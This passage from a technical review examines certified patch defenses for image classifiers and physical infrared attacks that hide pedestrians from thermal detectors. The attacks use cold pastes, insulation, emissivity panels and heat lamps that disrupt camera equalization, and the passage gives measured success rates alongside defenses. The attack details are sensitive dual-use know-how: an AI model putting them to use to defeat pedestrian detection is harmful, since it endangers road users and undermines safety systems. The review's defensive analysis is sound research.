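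This matters most to a defender who uses an existing network without retraining it. *PatchCensor* handles such networks by blocking the transformer's attention to hidden squares. Salman and colleagues trained their networks on bands, and dropping the black tokens instead of processing them made little difference to their transformers' accuracy. It mainly saved time. With the tokens dropped, their largest transformer ran 22 times faster than a convolutional network of comparable size. The certificate is valid whether the tokens are dropped or processed, because hidden pixels do not affect the label.

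The table shows ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch. The first four rows are from Salman and colleagues, and the last two are from Zhou and colleagues. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, ViT-B is a larger one, and VOT-CrossCert is a voting defense from 2024.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, same network undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-pixel bands, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
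| 19-pixel bands, ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| 19-pixel bands, ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| 37-pixel bands, ViT-B | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| VOT-CrossCert | not given | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE (masking) | not given | 81.4% | 53.4% |

### Why voting usually costs more clean accuracy

Even the best of these voting defenses loses more than 8 points of clean accuracy, while PatchCleanser loses less than one. The networks differ, but the main cause is the method. On a clean image, PatchCleanser normally returns a label that the classifier gave to 36 nearly complete copies of the image. A voting defense combines the results from many narrow views, even when there is no attack. With 19-pixel bands, each view contains only 8.5% of the image.

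Narrow views are enough to tell a dog from a truck, but often not enough to tell a dog from a cat. *PatchCensor* examined CIFAR-10 images that two such defenses classified correctly but could not certify. The strongest rival label was often a similar class, such as "cat" for an image of a dog or "truck" for an image of a car.

Wider bands help the classifier, but a patch touches more of them. With 37-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch touches 68 bands, so the lead must exceed 136. On ImageNet, the two effects roughly canceled out for certified accuracy, while clean accuracy rose by 4 points. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy dropped steeply once bands were wider than 4 pixels. The best band width for one kind of image may therefore be a poor choice for another.

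Voting does have an advantage when the incoming image may already carry a patch. By the same reasoning as in MRCert, a lead of more than 2Δ on that image proves that the clean original would have received the same label. To keep such a lead after an attack, the clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ, which is 200 of the 224 votes in the example. Few images have a lead that large, and Zhou and colleagues measured a round-trip certified accuracy of 12.1% for VOT-CrossCert with 32-pixel patches, compared with 15.6% for their own MRCert.

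### Four conditions

Masking and ablation certificates use different arithmetic, but anyone who relies on them against a physical attack needs the same four premises:

1. Locality: the attack changes only pixels inside the assumed region of the image that the model receives.
2. Size: the changed region fits the shape, size and number of patches that the certificate assumes.
3. Sufficiency: enough evidence of the object remains visible after masking or ablation for the model to decide correctly. For PatchCleanser, this means the right label under every pair of masks. For bands, it means a lead of more than 2Δ for the right label.
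4. Relevance: the remaining evidence belongs to the object, not to a background that happens to correlate with it.

Locality and size ensure that the attacked image x′ belongs to the threat set A(x). Sufficiency then completes the proof that F(x′) = y. If locality or size fails, the model's output may still be correct, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. If sufficiency fails, the defense issues no certificate for that image.

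The theorem holds whether or not the model bases its answer on relevant evidence. But a certificate from a test set means something in the field only if that evidence is relevant, because the same object may appear there against other backgrounds. Salman and colleagues similarly warn that their guarantee concerns the stability of a prediction, not its correctness. A benchmark partly addresses this by counting only images the model labels correctly, but it can't show that the model labeled them correctly for the right reason.

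The certification software checks sufficiency on every test image. It cannot check locality or size, because its inputs include no physical attacks. A published certified accuracy would be the same even if every real attack on the sensor violated the locality condition. Evidence for locality and size must come from measuring the sensor and the attack.

The two kinds of proof also differ in how they handle changes outside the assumed region. A masking proof fails if the mask leaves even one altered pixel visible, whereas a voting proof only needs the number of touched bands to stay within Δ, wherever those bands are. In the example, a 10-pixel patch touches 28 bands and one altered column far away touches another 19, for a total of 47, which is within the limit of 50. A radar echo that spreads along a whole row would exceed the limit by itself.

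### One street scene, four failures

A 224-pixel-wide photograph of a stop sign can show how each condition fails while the other three hold. In this example, the defender wants a guarantee against one patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

Locality fails if someone fixes a bright lamp to the sign. The lamp covers only 20 by 20 pixels, but the camera's automatic exposure darkens the whole frame. The sign is still easy to read, yet every band has changed and no mask can hide the change. Levine and Feizi tested a digital version on CIFAR-10 with an attack that slightly altered every pixel. Their method gives no guarantee against such an attack, and the defended model was somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended one.

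The size condition fails if there are two stickers instead of one. Two 32-pixel stickers can touch 100 bands, so the lead would have to exceed 200. Two 48-pixel stickers would require a lead of more than 264, which exceeds the total number of bands. Zhou and colleagues report that neither VOT-CrossCert nor PatchCURE could certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

The loss can be abrupt even with a single patch. Salman and colleagues list results for PatchGuard, an earlier defense that masks a network's internal features. A version built for patches covering 1% of the image had a certified accuracy of 32.3% at that size and 0% at 2%. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) similarly objects that derandomized smoothing's assumptions about patch size and placement often don't suit medical images, where artifacts may be irregular or scattered over several regions.

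Sufficiency fails if the sign is so far away that too few bands contain any of it, even when the patch is as assumed and the classifier relies only on the sign. *PatchCensor* tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures within their 32-pixel frames and retraining the classifier on them. With 4-pixel bands and a 5-pixel patch, the lead had to exceed 16 votes. Once the pictures had shrunk to 20 pixels, many leads fell below that threshold and certified accuracy dropped sharply. Salman and colleagues note that clean accuracy may also suffer when the useful signal comes from a small region that most bands miss.

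Relevance fails if nearly all the stop signs in the training photographs stand at street corners, because the classifier may then label bands that contain only houses and asphalt as "stop sign". The lead is large and the certificate is valid, but it would be just as valid if the sign were gone. On an open road, the same classifier might miss an unaltered sign.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found real cases of this kind in ImageNet. They removed one token at a time from photographs that three vision transformers all classified correctly, and measured how far confidence in the right label fell. For ping-pong balls, the most influential token outside the ball's bounding box mattered, on average, three to five times as much as the most influential one inside. For hockey pucks, the ratio was between three and four.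 Kang and colleagues point out that such objects may fill only one token, so the models infer the class from players and other surroundings. Some of ImageNet's boxes are drawn badly, which makes the ratios an imperfect measure of relevance, but they show that a correct label can depend mostly on context.

Sufficiency and relevance conflict for small objects. The following bounds are derived from the proofs and are not published results. An object o pixels wide appears in at most o + b − 1 bands of width b. With 19-pixel bands, the leading label needs at least 100 votes to be safe from a 32-pixel patch, even if no other label gets any. An object less than 82 pixels wide, a little over a third of the image width, appears in fewer than 100 bands, so some of the votes behind its certificate must come from bands that contain no part of it.

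For PatchCleanser, the limit is the size of the patch. A set of masks that can hide a 32-by-32 patch anywhere in the image can also hide any object that fits in a square of that size. If the image passes the two-mask check, the classifier gave the right label with the object completely covered, so it must have relied on the background.

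## Infrared patterns made with heat, insulation and emissivity

The attack in the stop-sign example was a set of altered pixels. Someone hiding from a thermal camera has to produce those pixels physically, using temperatures and surfaces. Researchers have published such attacks since 2021, nearly all designed to make an object detector miss a person or a vehicle. The patterns range from a small board to a full suit of clothes, so some meet the size condition of a one-patch certificate more easily than others. Even a small pattern may not have a purely local effect, because a hot object can also change distant pixels through the camera's equalization step.

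### Three ways to change a thermal image

The thermal signal, ε · B(T) + (1 − ε) · B(Tₛ), depends on two properties of the target, its surface temperature T and its emissivity ε. An attacker can change the temperature by adding or blocking heat, or change the emissivity while the temperature stays the same.

Bulbs and heating films raise the surface temperature T and make bright areas. Insulation keeps the heat of a body or an engine from reaching the outer surface, which then settles close to air temperature and looks dark against the rest of the target. Cold pastes, which many recent attacks use, draw heat out of the surface and also make dark areas.

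Emissivity works differently. If two areas of a surface have the same temperature but emissivities ε₁ and ε₂, their signals differ by

(ε₁ − ε₂) · (B(T) − B(Tₛ)).

The pattern therefore fades as the surroundings approach the temperature of the surface, and its contrast reverses if the surroundings are hotter. *AdvDyn* uses panels whose emissivity changes by 0.32 under a small voltage, and the thermal camera showed a 2 to 3 °C difference between the two states. By the formula, the panels must have been roughly 6 to 9 °C warmer than whatever they were reflecting.

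In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) leave out reflection. They take brightness to be proportional to ε · T⁴, the total radiation that a surface emits, and conclude that a change in air temperature rescales the whole pattern but preserves its contrast. A calculation that includes reflection casts doubt on this. Suppose a target at 20 °C stands in surroundings at 10 °C and carries materials with emissivities of 0.15 and 0.90. The low-emissivity areas are 83% darker than the others if only emission is counted, but only about 10% darker when reflection is included. The contrast grows when the surface reflects something colder, such as a clear night sky, so these patterns depend on the weather more than the simulation suggests.

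### Why the patterns are coarse

Infrared patterns look crude compared with printed color patches, partly because one material at one temperature produces only one gray value. The patches in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* are nearly uniform, while hot and cold pastes provide two gray values.

Heat also blurs a pattern's edges because it spreads sideways through the material. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, measured the temperature around a bulb and found that it falls from the center in a bell curve. Emissivity patterns can have sharper edges, since neighboring cells don't need different temperatures.

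The camera then removes some of the remaining detail. Several of these attacks used cameras with only 384 by 288 pixels, and *AdvDyn* reports that fine stripes and grids become badly distorted at long range. Most attackers therefore rely on patterns whose brightness changes slowly across the image (low spatial frequencies). Zhu and colleagues first computed a patch pixel by pixel. In simulation it lowered the detector's average precision by 74.57%, but they dropped it because its noisy texture was too hard to reproduce with real heat sources. A pattern of 22 soft-edged spots, with about a thousandth as many adjustable values, still lowered average precision by 64.12%.

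Unlike most infrared patterns, which are low-frequency, MEC-Patch produces a fine, high-contrast grid in the infrared image by alternating small cells of high- and low-emissivity material. Huang and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and they acknowledge that real manufacturing may not reproduce such fine patterns exactly.

### Attacks from 2021 to 2024

Zhu and colleagues built the first physical attack on a thermal person detector, a hand-held board 35 centimeters square with small bulbs. Volunteers walked the same path with this board, with a blank board and with nothing, at distances between 3 and 15 meters. The bulb board lowered average precision by 34.48% and the blank one by 14.91%, so more than two fifths of the bulb board's effect could come from covering part of the body.

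A board protects its carrier from one side only. In 2022 some of the same researchers presented clothing that wraps the whole body in a pattern of insulating blocks resembling a QR code. Hu and Shi (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, explain that the basic pattern repeats so that it still works when the camera sees only part of it. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* compares the two designs in simulation on the same images, where average precision fell from 100% to 35.88% with the bulb pattern and to 12.30% with the clothing.

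Attacks using hot and cold pastes followed in 2023. The attacker arranges the pastes in a grid of nine cells inside ordinary clothes, where bystanders can't see them. Strack and colleagues simulated this attack in the test described earlier. Heating films inside clothing also appeared in 2023.

*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, also from 2023, uses insulating patches with no internal pattern. The attacker chooses only the patch's shape and position. The paper describes the attacked image with the same formula as the threat set A(x), except that the content z is almost constant. In simulation, attack success fell from 93.6% to 59.68% when the patch kept its shape but was moved to random places, and to 54.16% when it was replaced with other shapes.

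In the same experiments, requiring a compact patch reduced the attack's success rate on the test images only from 100% to 93.6%. Without that requirement, the search could select any pixels on the person, and it scattered them like the squares of a QR code. With it, the pixels had to form a well-defined shape that someone could cut out. Practical constraints thus push attackers toward the kind of region that certificates assume, with little loss of success.

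In physical tests, the patch hid a standing person in 94.67% of video frames from the front at 4 meters. It hid the person in 83.38% of frames at an angle of 30 degrees, 77.25% at 6 meters and 76.70% when the person sat down. A patch on a vehicle hid the vehicle in 92.8% of 750 frames filmed from above.

Other attackers used several pieces. Hu and Shi placed two curved cold strips on a person and reported 94.83% success in simulation but 67.2% in physical tests. In *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024), Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi repeated a grid of cold patches around the clothing so that part of it faces the camera from every side. This attack, AdvGrid, had a 91.86% success rate in physical tests. Also in 2024, a group that had worked on the bulbs and the clothing designed infrared stickers for cars, using a three-dimensional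 model of the vehicle.

### Three attacks from 2026

Most of these attackers had to optimize a pattern for a particular person, pose or scene. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a single pattern, the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), that works on many people without further adjustment. It consists of cold patches with curved edges on a 6-by-6 grid, with some cells left empty. The pattern's width is a quarter of the height of the person's bounding box.

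UPPA succeeded in 92.59% of physical tests, which used 232 images taken at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 meters. Its success rate was 100% up to 6 meters and 85.29% at the longest distance. All these tests used one detector, YOLOv3. In simulation on a larger set of street images, UPPA fooled the same detector only 62.42% of the time. Its simulated success rate against other detectors ranged from 89.91% for Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, to 20.20% for DETR, which uses a transformer. The high physical success rate is therefore weak evidence of how UPPA would perform against other detectors or at longer distances.

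When Hu and colleagues let the outline's edges bend in more complicated ways, success in simulation fell from 62.42% to between 39% and 47%, probably because the cold areas broke into fragments.

MEC-Patch, from August 2026, attacks detectors that combine a visible and an infrared image. Such a detector can compare the two images, so a pattern that appears in only one may not fool the detector. Huang and colleagues divide a circular or elliptical patch into rings and sectors and give each cell a material with a chosen color and emissivity. Two cells can look alike in visible light but very different in infrared. The patch covers at most 30% of the target's bounding box.

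On three sets of paired images, MEC-Patch succeeded against 64.1% to 86.1% of targets, depending on the detector and the dataset. In simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, its success rate was 53.5% to 59.0%, compared with 15.2% to 21.4% for an earlier cross-modal patch. Patches covering 10% of the box had little effect, while those covering half of it hid nearly every target in one dataset. These results include no physical test and depend on the emission-only model of brightness.

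*AdvDyn*, from October 2026, changes its pattern to suit the background. It reports that a pattern designed for vegetation works poorly in a city, and vice versa. The first tests used fixed patches made from two materials. A general-purpose patch on the upper body succeeded in 94.45% of tests indoors, 82.42% in open country and 52.78% in a city, an average of 76.55%. A fixed patch designed for open country reached 91.18% there, but only 31.03% in the city.

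The switchable version is a rectangle of 6 by 4 panels, each of which the wearer can set to high or low emissivity. In open country, it reached 82.35% with the matching pattern and 68.63% with the wrong one. In the city, it reached 56.25% and 41.67%. Switching to the matching pattern therefore added about 14 percentage points in each setting. The abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but that figure comes from tests of the fixed patches.

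### Whether one patch can enclose the pattern

The bounds in this part are derived from the proofs and are not published results. They assume that the attack changes no pixels outside the pattern.

A one-patch certificate can cover a pattern made of separate pieces, because the threat set lets the attacker write any value inside P, including the original value. A pattern belongs to the threat set if some permitted position of P encloses all the altered pixels. In a 224-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch, two 8-pixel-wide strips that are 16 pixels apart fit into one patch, but a strip on the chest and another on the knee, 80 pixels below, are too far apart to fit.

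Ablation certificates with vertical bands are less restrictive here because they don't depend on a patch's height. The strips on the chest and the knee count as one patch if they lie within the same 32 columns.

| Attack | What the camera sees | Does a one-patch threat set include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb board of Zhu and colleagues | one square board | yes, if P is as large as the board |
| Insulating clothing, 2022 | a patterned garment over the whole body | only if P is about as large as the person |
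| Hot and cold pastes, 2023 | cells of a nine-cell grid | yes, if P encloses the grid |
| Learned-shape patches, 2023 | an irregular shape, sometimes in several pieces | yes, if P encloses every piece |
| Curves of Hu and Shi | two separate strips | only if P encloses both |
| AdvGrid of Tiliwalidi and colleagues | pieces repeated around the clothing | only if P encloses most of the clothed body |
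| Car stickers, 2024 | stickers that follow the shape of the car | depends on how far apart the visible ones are |
| UPPA of Hu and colleagues | curved cells within a square grid | yes, if P encloses the grid |
| MEC-Patch of Huang and colleagues | one circle or ellipse | yes, if P encloses it |
| *AdvDyn* | one rectangle on the upper body | yes, whichever pattern it shows |

The required size of P depends on how much of the frame the target fills. In a 384 by 288 image, the usual 2% patch is a square 47 pixels wide. If the UPPA pattern is about as tall as it is wide, it fits in this square when the person is at most 188 pixels tall, roughly two thirds of the frame's height. The bulb pattern's width in simulation was a fifth of the person's height, so it fits for a person up to 235 pixels tall. A circle covering 30% of a vehicle's box, as in MEC-Patch, needs a square with 38% of the box's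 area, so a 2% patch is large enough if the box fills no more than about 5% of the frame.

At surveillance distances, the compact patterns easily meet the size condition. But the defender loses visibility of the target, since a patch that is small compared with the frame may be large compared with a distant person.

Every pattern in the table also sits on the target, where detector certificates are weakest, as ObjectSeeker's results showed. These certificates are weaker still against two patches, so two well-separated strips are an especially hard case.

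A garment poses a more basic problem. The defender can meet the size condition by assuming a patch as large as the person, but then a mask that hides the garment also hides the person, as happens with small objects. With vertical bands, a garment as wide as its wearer touches every band in which the wearer appears, so more than half the votes for "person" must come from bands that show only background.

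A better proof can't remove this limit, because an attacker who controls every pixel of a person could reproduce the empty scene behind them. The attacked image would then be identical to a photograph with nobody in it, and no detector could give the right answer for both. Real clothing with two gray levels can't copy a background that closely, but the threat set doesn't exclude such copies.

Infrared patterns are coarse, so a defender could try to prove robustness to only a limited set of them. Nine cells with two possible values allow only 512 patterns, and 24 switchable panels allow about 16.8 million. Testing all 512 patterns at all 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel patch would take about 19 million runs of the model for each image. The proof would hold only for those patterns at the gray values, size and viewing angle tested, all of which vary with the weather and the wearer's movements.

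### Infrared defenses without a proof

The published defenses against these attacks use a different approach and have measured success rates. Every row in the table is for a detector based on YOLOv3, but the datasets differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. All the tests except the last are simulations.

| Attack | Defense | Success without defense | Success with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
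| Learned-shape patches | spatial smoothing | 93.6% | 85.6% |
| Learned-shape patches | gradient randomization | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Learned-shape patches | adversarial training | 93.6% | 64.6% |
| UPPA | adversarial training | 86.21% | 28.16% |
| UPPA, re-optimized | adversarial training | 86.21% | 36.89% |
| UPPA | locating and filling in the patch | 86.21% | 66.09% |
| Learned-shape patches | DIFFender | 84.4% | 14.8% |
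| Cross-modal patch | DIFFender | 89.1% | 10.2% |
| Cross-modal patch, physical test | DIFFender | 76.6% | 19.5% |

The first three rows come from *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*. Smoothing averages each pixel with its neighbors, which barely changes a patch that is already uniform. Gradient randomization adds random noise to the image, and adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set. Strack and colleagues object that these defenses target small changes spread over the whole image, so the test provides little evidence about defenses designed for patches.

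Adversarial training did much better against UPPA, probably because the training images contained UPPA patterns. Hu and colleagues then searched for a new pattern against the retrained detector, and the attack's success rate rose by almost 9 points. That search still used UPPA's family of shapes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different kind of patch would do better or worse against this detector.

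Strack and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence on one attack with patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), the random-patch training described earlier. Some of the random patches are blank, some contain noise and some are inverted parts of the image. In a test on 97 images with learned-shape patches, which were absent from its training, POD raised average precision from 0.50 to 0.91. Training took no longer than for an ordinary detector.

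Their controls suggest that POD works because it trains the detector on partly covered people. A patch of unoptimized random noise lowered the undefended detector's average precision from 0.92 to 0.64, so the detector was poor at finding people who were partly covered. With POD, average precision was 0.81 under random noise and 0.76 under hot and cold pastes, so the optimized pattern did only slightly more harm than random noise. Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patch attacks are less effective than earlier papers had implied. However, they simulated every attack, and their work predates the three attacks from 2026.

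DIFFender, presented in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), processes an image before it reaches the detector. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. DIFFender adds noise to the image and has the model remove it twice, once with a text prompt tuned for finding patches and once with no prompt. The two results differ most where there is a patch, so DIFFender masks that area and has the same model fill it in.

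The method had to be adapted for infrared. When Wei and colleagues applied the version for color photographs unchanged, YOLOv3 missed 42.2% of pedestrians in images without any attack, apparently because the defense added visible-light content to the thermal images. After they adapted the prompts and training to thermal images, YOLOv3 missed 7.0%. This is still a noticeable loss, because they had selected images in which the detector found every pedestrian without the defense.

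Like PatchCleanser, DIFFender masks the patch, but it predicts one position for the mask instead of trying a set of masks that covers every possible position. If an attacker finds a patch that the diffusion model fails to detect, the patch stays unmasked.

### Success rates beside certified figures

An attack's success rate gives an upper limit on a detector's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit. After adversarial training, the re-optimized UPPA pattern still hid 36.89% of the pedestrians that the detector would otherwise have found. At most 63.11% of them would therefore still be detected under the worst pattern in any threat set that includes this one, and a valid certificate for the same detector could not cover more. The lower limit is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 63.11%. Further attacks cannot raise it because they can only reduce the upper limit.

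Even the upper limits are hard to compare. The learned-shape attack succeeded 93.6% of the time in its original paper, 84.4% in tests by Wei and colleagues, and 23.66% in *AdvDyn*, which confined all the attacks it compared to the same region. The detectors and images also differed. A low success rate may therefore mean that the defense is good, or only that the attack was weak in that setting.

A defense's success also depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on color photographs against attacks that accounted for how it works, and it performed well. They describe no such attack for infrared, so the drop from 84.4% to 14.8% shows that DIFFender stops existing patches, but not how well it would stop one designed to evade it. A certificate covers such patches too, because the proof holds for every content of P, including every pattern a switchable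 patch can display.

Physical tests capture everything that the real patch and camera do to the image, including changes outside the patch, which a certificate assumes do not occur. When Wei and colleagues filmed a person wearing the cross-modal patch, the attack succeeded against DIFFender in 19.5% of frames from the front and 28.9% at 30 degrees.

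## When a hot object changes pixels elsewhere in a thermal image

The size estimates for infrared patterns assumed that a pattern changes only the pixels it covers. This is roughly true of a thermal sensor's readings but often false of the 8-bit image that a detector receives, because the camera rescales each reading according to what else is in the frame. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020) likewise write in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* that a hot object entering the view changes how other objects look after rescaling, but not their measured values.

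### From raw readings to an 8-bit image

Teledyne FLIR's *Boson+ Thermal Imaging Core Product Datasheet* (2025) describes the processing steps for one family of cameras. The camera first applies non-uniformity correction, because its pixels respond slightly differently to the same heat. Most of the correction values come from the factory, but the camera must update some during use as the sensor drifts. It then filters out noise and finally uses equalization to compress the 16-bit values to 8 bits.

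The simplest form of equalization is a linear stretch,

y = 255 · (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min),

where u is a pixel's raw value and u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest raw values in the frame. The hottest pixel therefore affects the brightness of nearly all the others.

Histogram equalization assigns gray levels in proportion to how many pixels have each raw value, so a sky that fills 60% of the frame gets 60% of the levels. Plateau equalization, a common variant, caps the count for any single value, which leaves more levels for small objects. The Boson+ uses this variant and by default reserves 20% of the histogram for linear mapping. It normally calculates the mapping from the full sensor.

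Pure histogram equalization limits how much a patch can change pixels elsewhere in the image, while a linear stretch has no such limit. In pure histogram equalization, a pixel's gray level is 255 times the share of pixels that are no warmer than it is. A patch covering 2% of the frame can change that share by at most 2 percentage points, so no pixel outside the patch changes by more than about 5 levels. This bound is derived here and has not been published.

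### What one lamp does to the rest of the frame

Suppose the raw values in a clean frame run from 7,000 to 7,600. Pixels on a person have a value of 7,500, and the background is at 7,300. A linear stretch maps these values to gray levels of about 212 and 127, a contrast of 85.

Now a lamp that reads 9,000 appears at the far edge of the frame. The range grows from 600 to 2,000. The person drops to level 64 and the background to 38, so the contrast is only about 25, although the person's raw value is still 7,500. A cold object also reduces contrast, because it lowers the bottom of the range. If a cold patch that reads 6,000 replaces the lamp, the contrast is 32, so some of the patterns worn on the body could have this effect too.

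A masking defense that works on the 8-bit image can cover the lamp, but the person stays at level 64 instead of 212. As with the lamp on the stop sign, nearly every visible pixel has changed, so no mask can hide the change and the input to every band is altered. The attacked image is therefore outside the threat set.

### Measurements on three cameras

*The Heat is On*, presented by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues in February 2026, measured the effect on the InfiRay T2S, FLIR Boson and XK-C130 cameras. The raw values in the example are realistic, since the paper reports 7,000 to 7,500 for people and about 9,500 for a source at 80 °C. The experiments used a ceramic heat lamp, which emits heat that drivers and pedestrians can't see.

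In the laboratory, the lamp lowered the brightness of a person in the T2S image by up to 91%, and still by 50% when it was 20 meters from the camera. Moving the person nearer, farther or up to 5 meters sideways made no difference. Glare would have faded with distance from the lamp, so this is good evidence that the whole frame changed. A linear stretch with an extra scale factor of 0.83 fitted the measurements.

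Bhupathiraju and colleagues then added recorded lamp images to raw frames from FLIR ADAS, a set of thermal street scenes. They tested three detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) and two fusion models, which combine thermal and visible images. They report a 50% loss of mean average precision for pedestrian detection and a 45% loss for the fusion models.

With the lamp at 150 °C, the pedestrian score fell from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN to below 0.1 for all three. With the lamp at 240 °C, one fusion model's score fell by 0.80 and the other's by 0.31, although the visible images were unchanged. Adding a visible-light camera therefore does not reliably protect a detector from this effect.

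These simulations applied a linear stretch to every frame, which probably overstates the average loss for cameras with plateau equalization. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that such cameras behave linearly when no peak in the histogram reaches the plateau limit. They found this condition in 19% of FLIR ADAS scenes at one common limit and in 32% at a higher one. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with Teledyne FLIR's description, in which a histogram without clipped peaks gives ordinary histogram equalization. Still, the T2S measurements show linear behavior, whatever its cause.

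Two other algorithms did little better in simulation. One equalizes each part of the image separately, so the lamp had to be in the same part as its target. The detectors still missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians. The other splits the histogram at the frame's average brightness, which a hot lamp shifts, and the detectors missed 72% to 87% of pedestrians.

Outdoors, the detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the lamp. With the lamp, they missed the pedestrian in every image from the T2S and the Boson. The researchers had set the Boson's plateau limit to trigger linear behavior, so its result is closer to a worst case than to normal use. They also mounted the cameras on a car and drove it at 40 km/h. The table gives the ranges across the three detectors, and its last column covers false pedestrians caused by calibration.

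| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | at least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | at least 83.6% |

In the moving tests for missed pedestrians, the person stood right beside the lamp, so those tests alone can't show whether the lamp affected the whole frame or only the area near it. The laboratory measurements are better evidence on this question.

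The paper gives the lamp's diameter and distance but not its share of the frame, which can be estimated by assuming a lens. On a 640 by 512 sensor with a 50-degree field of view, a lamp 10 centimeters wide fills about 0.05% of the frame at 5 meters and 0.003% at 20 meters. At 50 meters, where the car test began, it covers one or two pixels. With a 15-degree lens, it fills about 0.6% of the frame at 5 meters. The lamp easily fits inside the usual 2% patch, so the size condition holds and only the locality condition fails.

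### Marks from calibration and reflections in the lens

The same study found two effects that change the raw values. The first comes from non-uniformity correction. Many vehicle cameras recalibrate without a shutter by averaging each pixel's recent readings and subtracting what looks like drift. A hot object in view during recalibration raises the average for the pixels it covers. After the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting the excess, which leaves a dark mark in the object's shape.

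The mark took about 31 seconds to reach full strength on the T2S, 41 seconds on the XK-C130 and almost 3 minutes on the Boson, and it lasted until the next calibration. When the source was shaped like a person, detectors reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, sometimes minutes after the source had left the view. In simulation, the marks also fooled the two fusion models in up to 56.4% and 69.7% of images.

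The second effect is a ghost, a copy of a hot object that appears when heat reflects inside the lens. If the lens's optical center falls on pixel (x₀, y₀) and the object on (x, y), the ghost appears at

(2x₀ − x, 2y₀ − y),

which is the same distance away on the opposite side. Ghosts in ordinary photographs take the shape of the camera's aperture, but thermal ghosts keep the shape of the source. With a stationary Boson 2 meters from a person-shaped source, all three detectors reported the ghost as a pedestrian in every image. On a slowly moving robot, the rate was 76% for Faster R-CNN but only 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8.

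Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a countermeasure for each effect:

- For equalization, the camera ignores sharp spikes at the hot end of the histogram. This cut the loss of mean average precision from 50% to 4%. In outdoor images with a lamp beside a pedestrian, Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian 96.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the distance.
- For calibration, the camera stops updating a pixel's correction if it has risen for too many frames in a row. This removed the mark in their test and hardly affected the image of a person who stood in view for five minutes.
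- For ghosts, the camera finds very hot areas and dims the pixels opposite them. This suppressed every ghost in their tests.

These are empirical defenses, and the paper describes no test against an attacker who knows about them. The last one also introduces a new dependence between distant pixels, so, as described, it could dim the image of a real pedestrian standing opposite a hot object.

### Masking before equalization

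A defender who wants a proof can change the order of the steps. The argument here is derived from the masking proof and has not been published or tested. Let u be the raw frame, E the equalization step and m a mask. A defense that simply takes the camera's 8-bit output classifies E(u) ⊙ m. The alternative is to mask first and classify

E(u ⊙ m).

If u′ is the attacked raw frame and the mask hides the whole patch, then u′ ⊙ m = u ⊙ m. Equalization therefore receives the same input with or without the attack and returns the same output, whatever frame statistics it uses. In the lamp example, when the mask covers the lamp, the person has the same level as in the clean image under that mask. Masks that miss the lamp still give poor contrast, but PatchCleanser's proof allows for wrong labels under those masks.

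The minimum and maximum should be calculated from visible pixels only. Filling the masked pixels with zeros and counting them would stretch the range to 0–7,600 and leave the person with a contrast of 7 levels. The proof would still hold, since the masked pixels have the same fixed value in both frames.

Equalization must also use only the current frame. By default, the Boson+ adjusts its mapping gradually over several frames to prevent sudden flashes, so a lamp that has already left the view could still affect the image. FLIR's *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* recommends slowing the adjustment when a new object enters. This makes the video steadier but each frame more dependent on earlier ones.

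Running equalization separately for each mask adds little computing time. Equalization takes about 1 millisecond per frame according to Teledyne FLIR's figures, so 36 masks would add roughly 36 milliseconds on similar hardware to the 670 milliseconds PatchCleanser already needs. The defender has to take the camera's output before equalization, which the Boson+ allows.

The larger effect may be lower certified accuracy. If a mask hides a warm engine that was the hottest object in a clean frame, everything else becomes brighter. In the example, if the highest visible value falls from 7,600 to 7,500, the person's contrast rises from 85 to 102. To pass the two-mask check, the classifier has to give the right label at every brightness level the masks produce.

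Ablation is harder to adapt. Bands that miss the patch would again be identical in both frames, so the vote count would still be valid. But a 19-pixel band may contain only road at a nearly uniform temperature, and stretching that to 256 levels mostly amplifies sensor noise. It also removes the difference between a uniformly warm band and a uniformly cold one.

Ignoring extreme values is a simpler defense, but it doesn't provide a proof. FLIR describes an "outlier cut" that keeps unusually hot or cold objects from dominating the histogram, and the Boson+ datasheet lists its default as 0%. A cut of 1% at each end would ignore the lamp at 5 meters with either of the lenses assumed above, but an attacker with a 2% patch could still set the top of the range. If the cut is larger than the patch, the attacker can shift the limits only within the range of the scene's own values, but even small shifts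 break the equality that the proof needs.

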